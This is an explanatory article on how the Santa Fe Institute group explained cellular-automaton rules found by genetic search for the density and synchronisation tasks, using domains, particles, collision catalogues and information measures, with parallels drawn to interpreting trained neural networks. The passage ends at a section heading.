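# Explaining computation found by evolutionary search, and what it teaches about interpreting neural networks

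## What was evolved, and why did it need explaining?

A cellular automaton is a row of identical cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together at each time step. One fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its near neighbours. During the 1990s, a group at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico used genetic algorithms (search programs modelled on natural selection) to find rules that make such a row solve problems no single cell can solve. The search produced working rules that nobody had written or understood. The group then set out to explain them by treating the moving boundaries between patterned regions of the row as carriers of information. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das gave a full account in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998). People who study trained neural networks face a similar task, since nobody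 wrote the mechanisms inside those either.

### One update by hand

The radius of a rule is the number of neighbours it reads on each side. At radius 1 a neighbourhood has three cells, which can take eight different patterns, and a list of eight entries gives the cell's next state for each pattern. This list is the rule table. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, use the majority rule as their example, in which a cell takes whichever state is commoner in its neighbourhood:

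| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the nine-cell row 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 and join its ends, so that the ninth cell is the left neighbour of the first. The first cell holds a 1 with a 0 on either side. Its neighbourhood is 010, and the table gives 0. The second cell's neighbourhood is 101, which gives 1. All nine look-ups use the old row, and only then do the new states replace the old ones. After two updates the row stops changing:

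| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |

The Santa Fe group worked mostly at radius 3. A neighbourhood then has seven cells and 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, so 128 bits describe a rule completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such rules, far too many to try one by one.

### The density task

The main problem the group set was the density task, in which every cell in the row must become 1 if 1s were the majority at the start, and 0 otherwise. The row has to reach this state within twice as many steps as it has cells, and then stay there. An odd number of cells prevents ties.

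This task is trivial for an ordinary program, which can count the 1s. A cell can't count them, because its only memory is its own bit and it reads only seven of the row's 149 cells. The 1s may lie anywhere, so information has to cross the row, and at radius 3 it moves at most three cells per step.

The nine-cell example shows how majority voting, the obvious rule to try, fails. That row started with five 0s and four 1s, so it should have ended as all 0s, but it froze with a block of 1s next to a block of 0s. Each cell at the border between them is in its local majority, so it doesn't change. The radius-3 version freezes the same way. Crutchfield and colleagues tested it on 10,000 random rows at each of three lengths (149, 599 and 999 cells), and it scored zero at all three.

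Better rules exist, but no two-state rule of finite radius gives the right answer for every row of every length. That result dates from 1995, and Bušić, Fatès and colleagues later found a short proof, in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, that also covers rules with an element of chance. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a perfect radius-3 rule exists and turns some nine-cell row containing five 1s into a row containing six. Laying 99 copies of the original row end to end and adding 100 zeros gives a row of 991 cells, with 495 1s and 496 0s, so the correct answer is all 0s.

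Applying the rule once adds a 1 to each copy, because each cell inside the stretch of copies has the same neighbors it had on the nine-cell ring. Only the few cells next to the zeros can differ. The row now has at least 588 1s, which is a majority, so a perfect rule must turn it into all 1s. That is the wrong answer for the original row. The same argument with different padding rules out every other gain or loss, and longer rows extend it to larger radii. A perfect rule could therefore never change the number of 1s, so it could never make a mixed row uniform, as the task requires.

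Relaxed versions of the problem do have exact solutions. Perrotin, Balbi and Ruivo (2024), in *A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet*, list several, including one that changes the rule partway through the run. Their own solution adds sixteen extra symbols and updates the cells one at a time. The Santa Fe group wanted to know how well a plain rule could do and how it would work, so they didn't need an exact solution.

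They also set the synchronisation task, in which a rule must bring any starting row to a state where all cells alternate together, all 0s at one step and all 1s at the next. Das, Crutchfield and colleagues explain in *Evolving Globally Synchronized Cellular Automata* that neighbouring cells synchronise easily, but distant regions can end up out of phase, and the rule has to remove the borders between them.

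### The genetic algorithm

Each run of the search began with 100 random rule tables. In every generation, the program drew 100 new starting rows of 149 cells and ran every rule on every row for up to 298 steps. A rule's fitness was the fraction of rows it finished with all 149 cells correct.

The program copied the 20 fittest rules unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other 80 places, it picked pairs from those 20 at random, cut both 128-bit strings at the same point and swapped the tails. It then flipped each bit of the offspring with probability 0.016, or about two flips per child. The run ended after 100 generations. Selection depended only on the final row, not on how a rule reached its answer.

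The group scored rules in two ways, first for fitness and later, on a stricter test, for performance. The starting rows for fitness covered all densities evenly, so a row with 10 per cent 1s was as likely as one with 50 per cent. Most of these rows are easy because the split between 0s and 1s is not close. For performance, the group used 10,000 rows, setting each cell independently to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The number of 1s in a 149-cell row is then seldom more than a dozen away from half, so nearly every case is close.

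Mitchell and colleagues report that when they used the hard rows from the start, the search rarely improved on its initial population. The easy rows helped it make early progress but became a handicap later in a run, because rules that were already fairly good handled them easily and had little pressure to improve.

### What 300 runs produced

Crutchfield and colleagues ran the search 300 times from different random seeds. Every run settled on one of three strategies.

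In 11 runs the best rules used what the group called a default strategy, turning almost every row to 0s or almost every row to 1s, and so were right about half the time. In 280 runs the best rules were block-expanding rules. Some of these turn the row to all 0s unless it contains a large enough block of adjacent (or nearly adjacent) 1s, which then grows to fill the row. Others do the same with 0s and 1s swapped. Only 9 runs produced particle strategies, in which boundaries between patterned regions travel along the row and collide. The group analysed two particle rules most closely, φ-par-a and φ-par-b, or rule A and rule B for short.

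| Rule | Performance, 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (designed by hand) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Default, first example | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Default, second example | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.501 |
| Block-expanding, grows 0s | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Block-expanding, grows 1s | 0.643 | 0.513 | 0.502 |
| Rule A (particle) | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| Rule B (particle) | 0.766 | 0.687 | 0.641 |

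The figures for the evolved rules have a sampling error of about 0.005. The best radius-3 rules known in 1998 scored about 0.85 at 149 cells. Rules with smaller neighbourhoods performed poorly. No radius-1 rule scores above about 0.5, and none of another 300 runs at radius 2 scored above 0.58.

Block-expanding rules typically had a fitness of about 0.9, so they looked like good solutions by the score that guided the search. Their performance on coin-toss rows was only around 0.65, and it fell to chance level when the rows had 999 cells.

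Rough arithmetic on an idealised rule shows how this can happen. The rule outputs "1s" whenever the row contains an unbroken block of seven 1s. In a 149-cell row with the 1s scattered at random, the chance of such a block is about 2 per cent when 30 per cent of the cells are 1s, and above 95 per cent when 70 per cent are. The block is therefore a good clue to the majority, and averaged over all densities the rule is right roughly nine times in ten, which matches the fitness the group measured. The clue is weak when the row is evenly split, where the chance of a block is about 44 per cent. A longer row has more places for a block to occur, so at 999 cells an evenly split row contains one about 98 per cent of the time. The rule then outputs "1s" for nearly every close case, and is right on about half of them.

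So the clue depends on the length of the row, and the search tested rules on rows of only one length. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) reported the same problem from an earlier experiment in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*. One of their best rules grew blocks of 0s. On rows of 599 and 999 cells with slightly more 1s than 0s, it went to all 0s almost every time. They described this as over-fitting to the row length used in the search. *Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata for Density Classification* (2025), which uses a genetic algorithm on a quantum version of the task, also notes that a rule that works at one size may fail at others.

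Rule A's score also falls on longer rows, but only from 0.775 to 0.728, so the rule doesn't work by detecting a block of some fixed size.

### The failed replication

The project began with the 1993 paper, which tried to repeat someone else's result. Christopher Langton had proposed summarising a rule by a single number, λ, which for two-state rules is the fraction of entries in the rule table that are 1. He sampled many rules at each value of λ and found that, on average, behaviour went from static to periodic to complex to chaotic as λ rose from zero. He hypothesised that rules capable of complicated computation are most likely to lie near the border between order and chaos.

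Norman Packard tested the idea in 1988 by evolving radius-3 rules for the density task. The final populations clustered around λ = 0.23 and 0.83, close to where average behaviour turned chaotic. Packard concluded that evolution tends to select rules at "the edge of chaos" when a task demands complex computation.

Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar search 30 times. Their rules clustered at λ values of about 0.43 and 0.57, with none in the two regions where Packard's had gathered. They also argued that Packard's values were wrong for this task. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row reverses the correct answer, so a good rule should treat the two states evenly. If the table has many more 0s than 1s, the rule will remove 1s from some rows where 1s have a narrow majority, and may leave 0s in the majority. Good rules should therefore have λ close to one half. The GKL rule, designed by Gács, Kurdyumov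 and Levin for work on reliable computation, has λ of exactly one half and scored about 0.98 on evenly spread densities. No rule in the 30 runs scored higher than about 0.95.

The GKL rule has λ = 1/2, which Langton's averages place in the middle of the chaotic region, but its behaviour isn't chaotic. Rules with the same λ vary widely, so an average over them need not describe any one rule. λ depends only on how many 1s the rule table contains, not on which neighbourhoods they belong to.

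Drift partly explains the two peaks in λ, at 0.43 and 0.57. When the group switched off selection and had the program pick parents at random, the populations still moved to λ ≈ 1/2 within about ten generations, because most possible rule tables have λ near that value. With selection on, the peaks appeared from about generation 35. To explain them, the group had to look at what the rules were doing, because nobody could have worked that out from λ. A rule that grows blocks of 1s can fail if it accidentally creates such a block in a row that is mostly 0s. A table with fewer 1s makes this less likely, so these rules settled below one half, and the rules that grow blocks of 0s settled above it.

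I would not read this as a refutation of Langton's general idea, and neither did the group.

They claimed only that the published evidence for it did not hold up. They did not know why the two experiments gave different results, and they couldn't obtain all of Packard's settings. They suspected a feature of the original search that penalised rules too similar to existing ones, but when they added a version of it to their own search, they still saw the same two peaks near one half. Their remaining guess was that Packard's program kept the population from converging by injecting more randomness, through a higher mutation rate and the regular addition of new random rules.

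### The same problem in trained networks

A neural network computes by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, over many examples in whatever direction reduces a measured error. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal roles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that such explanations must be falsifiable, meaning some observation could prove them wrong.

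In research on interpreting neural networks, features are the variables a network computes with, such as whether a sentence is in French. They generally don't correspond to single units or weights, so researchers have to propose them and then look for them. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. Ablation means removing or altering one part of a system to see what changes.

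An evolved rule and a trained network both need explaining because a search procedure kept whatever improved a score, and no designer chose the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write of networks that "we did not design these systems". Das and colleagues made much the same point about their automata in 1995. Mutation and crossover change the rule table, which they compare to a genotype, while selection acts on the behaviour of the whole row, which they compare to a phenotype. It is very hard to predict that behaviour by studying the rule table.

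Anyone can inspect all of rule A, just as anyone can inspect every weight of a neural network whose weights are available, and rule A is far smaller. Written in hexadecimal, where each digit stands for four bits, its complete table is 0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F. Those 32 digits determine what the rule does on any row, and a reader can check any single update against them by hand. But the digits don't show how the row comes to settle on the majority. Mitchell and colleagues thought it almost always impossible to work that out from the bits of a rule table, so they turned to the patterns that the rule produces as it runs.

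## How are domains and particles found?

When the successive rows of rule A are printed one below another, most of the picture is plain white, plain black or fine checkerboard. These regions are easy to see, but an explanation that relies on them needs a definition that lets a program decide which cells belong to a region. Crutchfield and Jim Hanson developed one in the early 1990s. It is part of computational mechanics, Crutchfield's theory, which describes a process by the smallest set of states needed to predict it.

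### What counts as a domain

A set of strings is a regular language if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can tell which strings belong to it. A finite-state machine of this kind reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a short list of states, and each state has instructions of the form "on reading this symbol, move to that state". If the machine meets a symbol for which its current state has no instruction, it rejects the string. For the checkerboard pattern, two states are enough:

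| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last cell was 0 | reject | move to "last cell was 1" |
| Last cell was 1 | move to "last cell was 0" | reject |

The machine may start in either state. It accepts 010101 and 10101, and it rejects 0110 at the third symbol. It needs only two states, however long the string is. But the strings with more 1s than 0s don't form a regular language, because a machine would need an unlimited running count to recognise them. So the patterns that fill the row are much simpler to recognise than whether a string has more 1s than 0s.

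A domain is a regular language that meets two conditions. The rule must map the language onto itself, either at every step or after some fixed number of steps. The machine for the language must also be strongly connected, meaning that a path leads from every state to every other. This ensures that the same pattern can occur anywhere along the row.

The hexadecimal table of rule A shows that the checkerboard meets the first condition. Every cell in a checkerboard has the neighbourhood 0101010 or 1010101, which are 42 and 85 in binary. If the table's 128 bits are numbered from zero, bit 42 is 0 and bit 85 is 1. The middle cell of 0101010 therefore changes from 1 to 0, and the middle cell of 1010101 changes from 0 to 1. Every cell flips, so the row is still a checkerboard.

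The second condition excludes rows like the ones on which majority voting froze. One example is the set of all rows that consist of some 0s followed by some 1s. The majority rule leaves these rows unchanged when both blocks are long, so the set meets the first condition. It fails the second because once its machine has read a 1, it can never return to the state for 0s. Such a row contains a border, which the definition has to distinguish from a domain.

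For less obvious patterns, a program can do the check. The rule can be written as a machine that reads one row and outputs the next. At radius 3 this machine has 64 states, one for each possible string of the last six cells read. The program combines it with the machine for the candidate pattern, reduces the result to the smallest equivalent machine, and compares that with the candidate's machine. For the checkerboard, the combined machine has 2 × 64 = 128 states. Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Upper Bound on the Products of Particle Interactions in Cellular Automata* that for any exactly repeating pattern, the program can discard half the remaining states six times because nothing leads into them, which leaves two states for the checkerboard.

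Finding candidate domains is harder than checking them. Rupe and Crutchfield (2018), in *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures*, describe the procedure as "guess and check" because no general method solves for a rule's domains. A program can guess by listing all possible machines in order of size. Crutchfield and colleagues didn't need to do this for the evolved rules because they could see the patterns. A pattern that repeats exactly over a large enough patch of space and time is easy to prove to be a domain.

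### The filter, cell by cell

Once the domains are known, the next step is to remove them and look at what remains. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, build a filter by joining the machines for all the domains with extra transitions, called wall transitions. The filter scans a row from left to right, and outputs "domain" when it moves within one domain's machine and "wall" when it has to cross from one machine to another.

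Here is a small filter for rule A's three patterns (all 0s, all 1s and checkerboard):

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In 0s | stay; domain | go to "just left 0s"; wall |
| In 1s | go to "just left 1s"; wall | stay; domain |
| Checkerboard, last cell 0 | go to "in 0s"; wall | go to "checkerboard, last cell 1"; domain |
| Checkerboard, last cell 1 | go to "checkerboard, last cell 0"; domain | go to "in 1s"; wall |
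| Just left 0s | go to "checkerboard, last cell 0"; domain | go to "in 1s"; domain |
| Just left 1s | go to "in 0s"; domain | go to "checkerboard, last cell 1"; domain |

The last two states are needed because one cell doesn't always identify the new domain. After a run of 0s, a 1 might begin a block of 1s or a checkerboard, and the next cell shows which. The group's own filter for rule A also has opening states for the start of a scan, before the domain has been identified. It may have to go round the ring a second time to label those first cells.

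Below is a 20-cell stretch of a longer row, with 0s continuing to the left and 1s to the right. The later rows follow from rule A's table. A dot stands for "domain" and W for "wall":

| Step | Cells | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | . . . . . . . W . . . . . . W . . . . . |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | . . . . . . W . . . . . . . . W . . . . |
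| 2 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | . . . . . W . . . . . . . . . . W . . . |

At step 0 the filter starts in the state "in 0s" and reads seven 0s without leaving it. The 1 in cell 8 breaks the pattern, so the filter outputs a wall. Cell 9 is a 0, so the new region is a checkerboard, and cells 10 to 14 fit it. Cell 15 should be a 0 but is a 1, so the filter outputs a second wall. Over the next two steps, the left wall moves one cell left per step and the right wall moves one cell right. The unfiltered cells show a growing checkerboard, and the filtered version shows its two boundaries as particles moving apart.

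A wall's exact position depends on the scan direction. Scanning step 0 from right to left puts the walls at cells 6 and 13 instead of 8 and 15. Crutchfield and colleagues therefore define a particle as all the cells from one position to the other, so the left particle occupies cells 6 to 8 and the right one cells 13 to 15.

### A rule where the eye fails

For rule A, the filter mostly cleans up patterns that are already visible, so elementary rule 18 is a better test. Elementary rules have radius 1 and two states, and there are 256 of them, numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it holds a 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours holds a 1. From a random start, the rule produces what looks like noise scattered with triangles.

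The noise follows a simple pattern over most of the row, where every other cell is 0 and the cells between are free to be 0 or 1. The machine for this language alternates between two states, one that accepts only a 0 and one that accepts either symbol. The rule preserves the pattern because a free cell has a 0 on both sides and so becomes 0, while a fixed 0 lies between two free cells and becomes 1 if they differ. The fixed and free cells therefore swap places at every step. An earlier statistical study had found this pattern, and the machine-based check later proved that the rule preserves it.

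Inside this domain the 1s can stand only on every second cell, so any two successive 1s have an odd number of 0s between them. An even number means that the pattern has slipped by one cell. These slips are rule 18's particles. The rows below, on a ring of 13 cells, contain exactly one:

| Step | Row | Cells of the particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 7 to 10 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 8 to 9 |
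| 2 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 4 to 9 |

The particle changes width and drifts with no fixed velocity. Mathematicians have shown that, on an infinite row with a random start, such particles follow random walks and destroy each other in pairs when they meet. The rule is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the starting row, which sets the free cells on either side of each particle.

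Counting cells shows why particles vanish in pairs. The ring can be divided into pieces, each made of a 1 and the 0s between it and the next 1. A piece with an even number of 0s has an odd length, and each such piece marks a particle. The lengths add up to the number of cells, so a ring of 13 cells has an odd number of particles as long as any 1 remains, and one particle can't disappear alone. Each particle shifts the pattern by one cell, and a second particle shifts it back, so when two meet, the regions on their outer sides already match.

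Crutchfield and colleagues conclude that random walks with annihilation account for everything the particles in rule 18 do, so there are no larger groupings of particles left to discover. We learn much more about the rule from this than from the label "chaotic".

### From filtered rows to a catalogue

The particles of the evolved rules are more orderly than those of rule 18. Each returns to the same form after a fixed number of steps, called its period, and in that time moves a fixed number of cells, called its displacement. Its velocity is the displacement divided by the period. One particle in a rule evolved for the synchronisation task moves six cells to the right every two steps, so its velocity is 3 cells per step, the fastest possible at radius 3.

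None of this applies to the first few steps of a run, when the row is still a jumble. The condensation time is the first step at which domains and particles describe the whole row. Crutchfield and colleagues count a domain at that point only if it is at least as wide as a neighbourhood, which is seven cells at radius 3. A program measures the condensation time by scanning rows with a filter that recognises both domains and particles, and recording the first row in which the filter recognises everything. Hordijk and colleagues (1998) put the average at about 12 steps for one evolved density rule on 149 cells.

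The particle catalogue lists a rule's domains, its particles and the results of collisions. In the paper on collision products, Hordijk, Shalizi and Crutchfield give the catalogue for an evolved synchronising rule. This rule has a single domain, in which the cells are all 0 at one step and all 1 at the next. Two regions of this domain can be in step or out of step with each other.

| Particle | Regions on its two sides | Period | Displacement | Velocity |
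|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | in step | 4 | −1 | −1/4 |
| β | out of step | 2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| γ | in step | 8 | −1 | −1/8 |
| δ | in step | 2 | 0 | 0 |

When any other particle meets a β, the result is a β. When any two of α, γ and δ meet, the result is an α. These collisions are enough to predict that the rule will fail. The β particles mark the borders that the rule has to remove, but no collision on the list removes one. They can't destroy each other because they all move at the same velocity and never meet. A row that still contains a β after condensation will therefore never synchronise. The 1998 paper lists a synchronising rule under the same label, with a measured performance of zero.

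### How many things can a collision do?

A catalogue is only useful if its list of collisions is complete. The same two particles may produce different results depending on their phases, the points in their cycles at which they meet, so in principle an analyst has to try every combination of phases. Hordijk and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of possible results, which removes most of this work.

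Suppose the particles have periods P₁ and P₂ and approach each other at a relative velocity Δv. The rule is deterministic, so the result depends only on their phases and the distance between them. After a number of steps equal to the least common multiple of the two periods, both particles are back in their starting phases and the gap has shrunk by that number times Δv. A pair that starts in the same phases but farther apart by this distance will therefore reach the original arrangement and give the same result. Counting only the distinct combinations of phases and distance gives P₁P₂Δv different approaches.

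The domain between the particles rules out most of these. If its pattern repeats every S cells, then with the phases held fixed the gap can grow only by whole repeats, which divides the count by S. If the domain has T phases in time, the phase of the first particle fixes the phase of the domain, and that allows only one in T of the second particle's phases. So the number of different products n satisfies

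n ≤ P₁P₂Δv / (T × S).

They tested the bound by trying all the possible approaches in several cases:

| Collision | P₁, P₂ | Δv | T | S | Bound | Products found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary rule 54, two moving particles | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The synchronising rule above, α and β | 4, 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another evolved synchronising rule | 8, 2 | 7/4 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
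| Elementary rule 110, two moving particles | 15, 42 | 1/15 | 1 | 14 | 3 | 3 |

For rule 110, the bound reduces 630 combinations of phases to three. For rule 54, the two moving particles have a period of 2, because the states that the filter passes through while reading each particle repeat every second step. This gives a bound of 1. The particles look the same at every step, so their period appears to be 1, but using that value in the formula gives a bound of one quarter, which cannot be right.

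In the third case, 14 different approaches lead to only four products. Identifying one of 14 equally likely approaches takes about 3.8 bits, but four products can carry at most two bits, so the collision discards some of the information the particles carried into it. In this sense, a collision can act as a decision. The proof covers only domains that repeat exactly, so it doesn't extend to rule 18, whose particles have no period to put into the formula.

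### Finding structure without choosing the domains

So far, somebody has had to propose the domains. Crutchfield's theory also offers a way to infer them from data, called epsilon-machine reconstruction. It treats two histories as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. Each class of equivalent histories is a causal state. The epsilon-machine consists of these states and the transitions between them, and no smaller set of states predicts as well.

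When we apply the procedure along a row, a cell's "history" is everything to its left. In rule 18's domain, if the last two cells were 0 and 1, the next must be 0. If they were 1 and 0, the next is equally likely to be either. A run of 0s may not show which cells are free, but a single 1 anywhere before it does. Grouping histories by what can follow them leaves two lasting groups, which are the two states of the domain's machine. The procedure thus finds the "every other cell" pattern from statistics alone, but the analyst must still prove that the rule preserves it.

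Reading along the row ignores time, and treating each whole row as a single symbol is impractical because there are far too many possible rows. *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues, 2005) uses light cones instead. A cell's past light cone contains every earlier cell that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains every later cell that it could influence. At radius 1, each cone widens by one cell on each side per step. Two past cones belong to the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for the future cone.

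Their program estimates these states from a recorded run. It counts which futures followed each past cone that occurred, then goes through the cones in random order and sorts them into groups. Each cone joins the first group whose futures don't differ significantly from its own in a statistical test, or starts a new group if there is none. Finally, the program scores each cell by the negative logarithm of its state's probability, so rarer states score higher. Shalizi and colleagues call this score the local statistical complexity. Domains fill most of the picture, so their states are common and score low, and particles stand out with higher scores.

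The same program found the particles of rules 110 and 54, although the two rules have quite different domains and a filter built for one would give meaningless output on the other. It also found the small particles of rule 54 that are only shifts in the background pattern and are hard to see in the raw cells.

Rupe and Crutchfield object that a single score per cell helps a person inspect a picture but isn't enough to distinguish one kind of particle from another. They keep the state labels and search for domains, which are regions where the labels repeat under fixed shifts in space and time. A particle is a narrow strip of other labels that has domain on both sides and persists from step to step. On rule 54, the method recovered eight domain states, which match the eight states of the machines that earlier work had derived from the rule, one for one. On rule 18, the labels formed a checkerboard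 of two states, one for the fixed 0s and one for the free cells, although the cells themselves show no such regularity.

This agreement has been observed, but nobody has proved that the two definitions must pick out the same domains. One concerns sets of rows that a rule preserves, and the other concerns symmetries in the record of a run. *Spacetime Symmetries, Invariant Sets, and Additive Subdynamics of Cellular Automata* (2018) sets out this contrast formally. The second definition doesn't require the rule, so it can be used on systems whose rule is unknown. Later work, *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023), compares local causal states with spectral methods, which break the motion of a system into component patterns, and reports that both lead to the same kind of coherent structure. The review *Emergence* (2025) counts Rupe and Crutchfield's work as progress but lists many open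 problems for measures of this type.

### Measuring transfer directly

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, and their co-author Albert Zomaya started from what particles are supposed to do. If particles carry information, then a measure of information transfer should be high where they pass. They used transfer entropy, which asks how much better one can predict a cell's next state by looking at a neighbour as well as at the cell's own past. The local version gives a value for each cell at each step:

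transfer = log₂ [ p(next state, given own past and neighbour) / p(next state, given own past) ].

In a checkerboard that flips at every step, a cell's past is 0, 1, 0, 1 and its next state is certain. The neighbour adds no information, so the transfer is zero. When a particle arrives, the cell enters a state that its past made unlikely. If the past gave that state a probability of 1/16 and knowing the neighbour's state makes it certain, the transfer is four bits.

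Particles stood out as the main carriers of information, and Lizier and Prokopenko present this as the first quantitative evidence for a long-held belief. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) applies the measure to one of the evolved particle rules, the most relevant test here, and finds that information transfer is concentrated in the particles, mostly at their leading edges. Related measures, reviewed in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), show that domains and stationary particles mainly store information and that collisions modify it.

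I put some weight on this because the measure contains no list of domains and could have given a different answer. But it doesn't cleanly measure cause and effect. In the evolved rule's setting, domains also show a small transfer wherever particles are common, because the absence of an expected particle is informative. Rule 18 presents a deeper difficulty, because in its domain a fixed 0 becomes 1 exactly when its two free neighbours differ. Neither neighbour alone gives any information about the result, but both together determine it. The transfer from one neighbour is therefore zero when measured alone and one bit when the other neighbour is already known. Rupe and Crutchfield cite published critiques of transfer entropy and consider its use on cellular automata still at an early stage.

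### Where the filters differ, and what they need

All these methods find much the same particles when the background repeats exactly, as in rules 54 and 110, but their results start to differ when the background is disordered. In the small rule 18 example, the particle went from two cells wide to eight in a single step, and its left edge jumped five cells, although nothing in that rule can travel faster than one cell per step. The filter built from domains allows such jumps because it processes each row separately. Local causal states prevent them and give a narrower particle. Rupe and Crutchfield found strong agreement once they imposed the speed limit on both methods. But for rule 18 their method also left extra states that belonged neither to the domain nor to a particle, and they could not explain why.

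Shalizi and colleagues also used a second filter, local sensitivity, which is close to ablation. It changes a small patch of cells in every possible way, runs the automaton forward, and measures how far the effects spread. On rule 110, both this filter and the complexity filter pick out the particles, but their scores across the whole picture are almost uncorrelated (0.014). On rule 146, which has a disordered background with wandering boundaries, the two filters give opposite rankings. The boundaries are complex but insensitive, because the cells on either side determine how they move. So a structure can be easy to detect and useful for prediction without controlling what the system does.

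Each method leaves some choices to the analyst:

| Method | What the analyst supplies |
|---|---|
| Domain filter | The rule, the domains (or a search for them) and a way to reconcile the two scan directions |
| Local sensitivity | The size of the altered patch, the number of steps to follow, and a system that one can alter and rerun |
| Local causal states | The depth of the light cones, enough data, and extra sorting when the domain is disordered |
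| Local transfer entropy | The length of the past, and which other neighbours to treat as known |

McTague and Crutchfield have automated the construction of the domain filter, though this takes a lot of computation. The results of the other methods depend heavily on their settings. Rupe and Crutchfield could use past cones three steps deep for rule 54, but needed eight steps for rule 18 and ten for rule 22. In unpublished work, Crutchfield and McTague found a domain for rule 22, although Shalizi and colleagues had read its nearly uniform sensitivity as a sign that it has no independent objects. With the deeper cones, the rule's local causal states also form a regular tiling that repeats every four cells and every four steps. If an automatic filter finds no structure, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

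Deeper cones also take more work to analyze, because there are more possible ones, especially at larger radii. In a deterministic automaton, the oldest row of a cone determines the rest. At radius 1, a cone three steps deep starts from seven cells, so there are at most 128 different cones. At radius 3, the radius of the evolved rules, it starts from 19 cells, so there are at most 524,288. The one-dimensional examples in both papers on causal states have radius 1.

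These methods use no information about the task. In the 20-cell example, they could show that two boundaries are moving apart at one cell per step and carrying information, but not that the information concerns which of two regions was larger. To learn that, the group had to follow the particles of rule A from the starting row to the final answer.

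## How did the best-studied evolved rule find the majority?

After the first few steps, a row under rule A consists of stretches of 0s, stretches of 1s and stretches of checkerboard. Each kind can have either of the others on its right, so there are six possible boundaries. Crutchfield and colleagues gave each one a Greek letter. (They reuse the letters from rule to rule, so these particles are unrelated to the α, β, γ and δ of the synchronising rule.)

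| Particle | On its left | On its right | Velocity (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0s | 1s | splits after one step |
| β | 1s | 0s | 0 |
| γ | 0s | checkerboard | −1 |
| μ | checkerboard | 1s | +1 |
| η | 1s | checkerboard | +3 |
| δ | checkerboard | 0s | −3 |

A negative velocity means that the particle moves left. An α splits into a γ and a μ, which move apart with new checkerboard between them, as in the 20-cell example of the filter. The catalogue lists five collisions:

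| Particles that meet | Result |
|---|---|
| β and γ | η |
| μ and β | δ |
| η and δ | β |
| η and μ | both vanish, leaving 1s |
| γ and δ | both vanish, leaving 0s |

Each collision's result follows from the regions on either side of it. When a β meets a γ, the 0s between them disappear, leaving 1s on the left and checkerboard on the right. The boundary between those two regions is an η. The other four collisions work the same way. The catalogue leaves out collisions of three particles at once.

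### A collision in the cells

The rule table contains no entry for "β meets γ". The collision comes from ordinary look-ups, as this 20-cell stretch shows. The 1s continue to the left and the checkerboard continues to the right:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
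| 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 5 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| 6 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |

The β is the pair 0 1 in cells 5 and 6. Under rule A, a border between 1s and 0s always takes this form and stays in place until something reaches it. The γ is the left edge of the checkerboard, which moves from cell 11 to cell 10 in the first step. For the next few steps, the cells between the β and the γ are a jumble. By step 5 the 1s have reached the checkerboard. Their edge is the η, which travels at three cells per step and moves from cell 16 to cell 19 in the last step.

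So a real collision takes several steps and the particles have some width. The calculations below ignore both and treat the particles as points.

### Comparing two lengths

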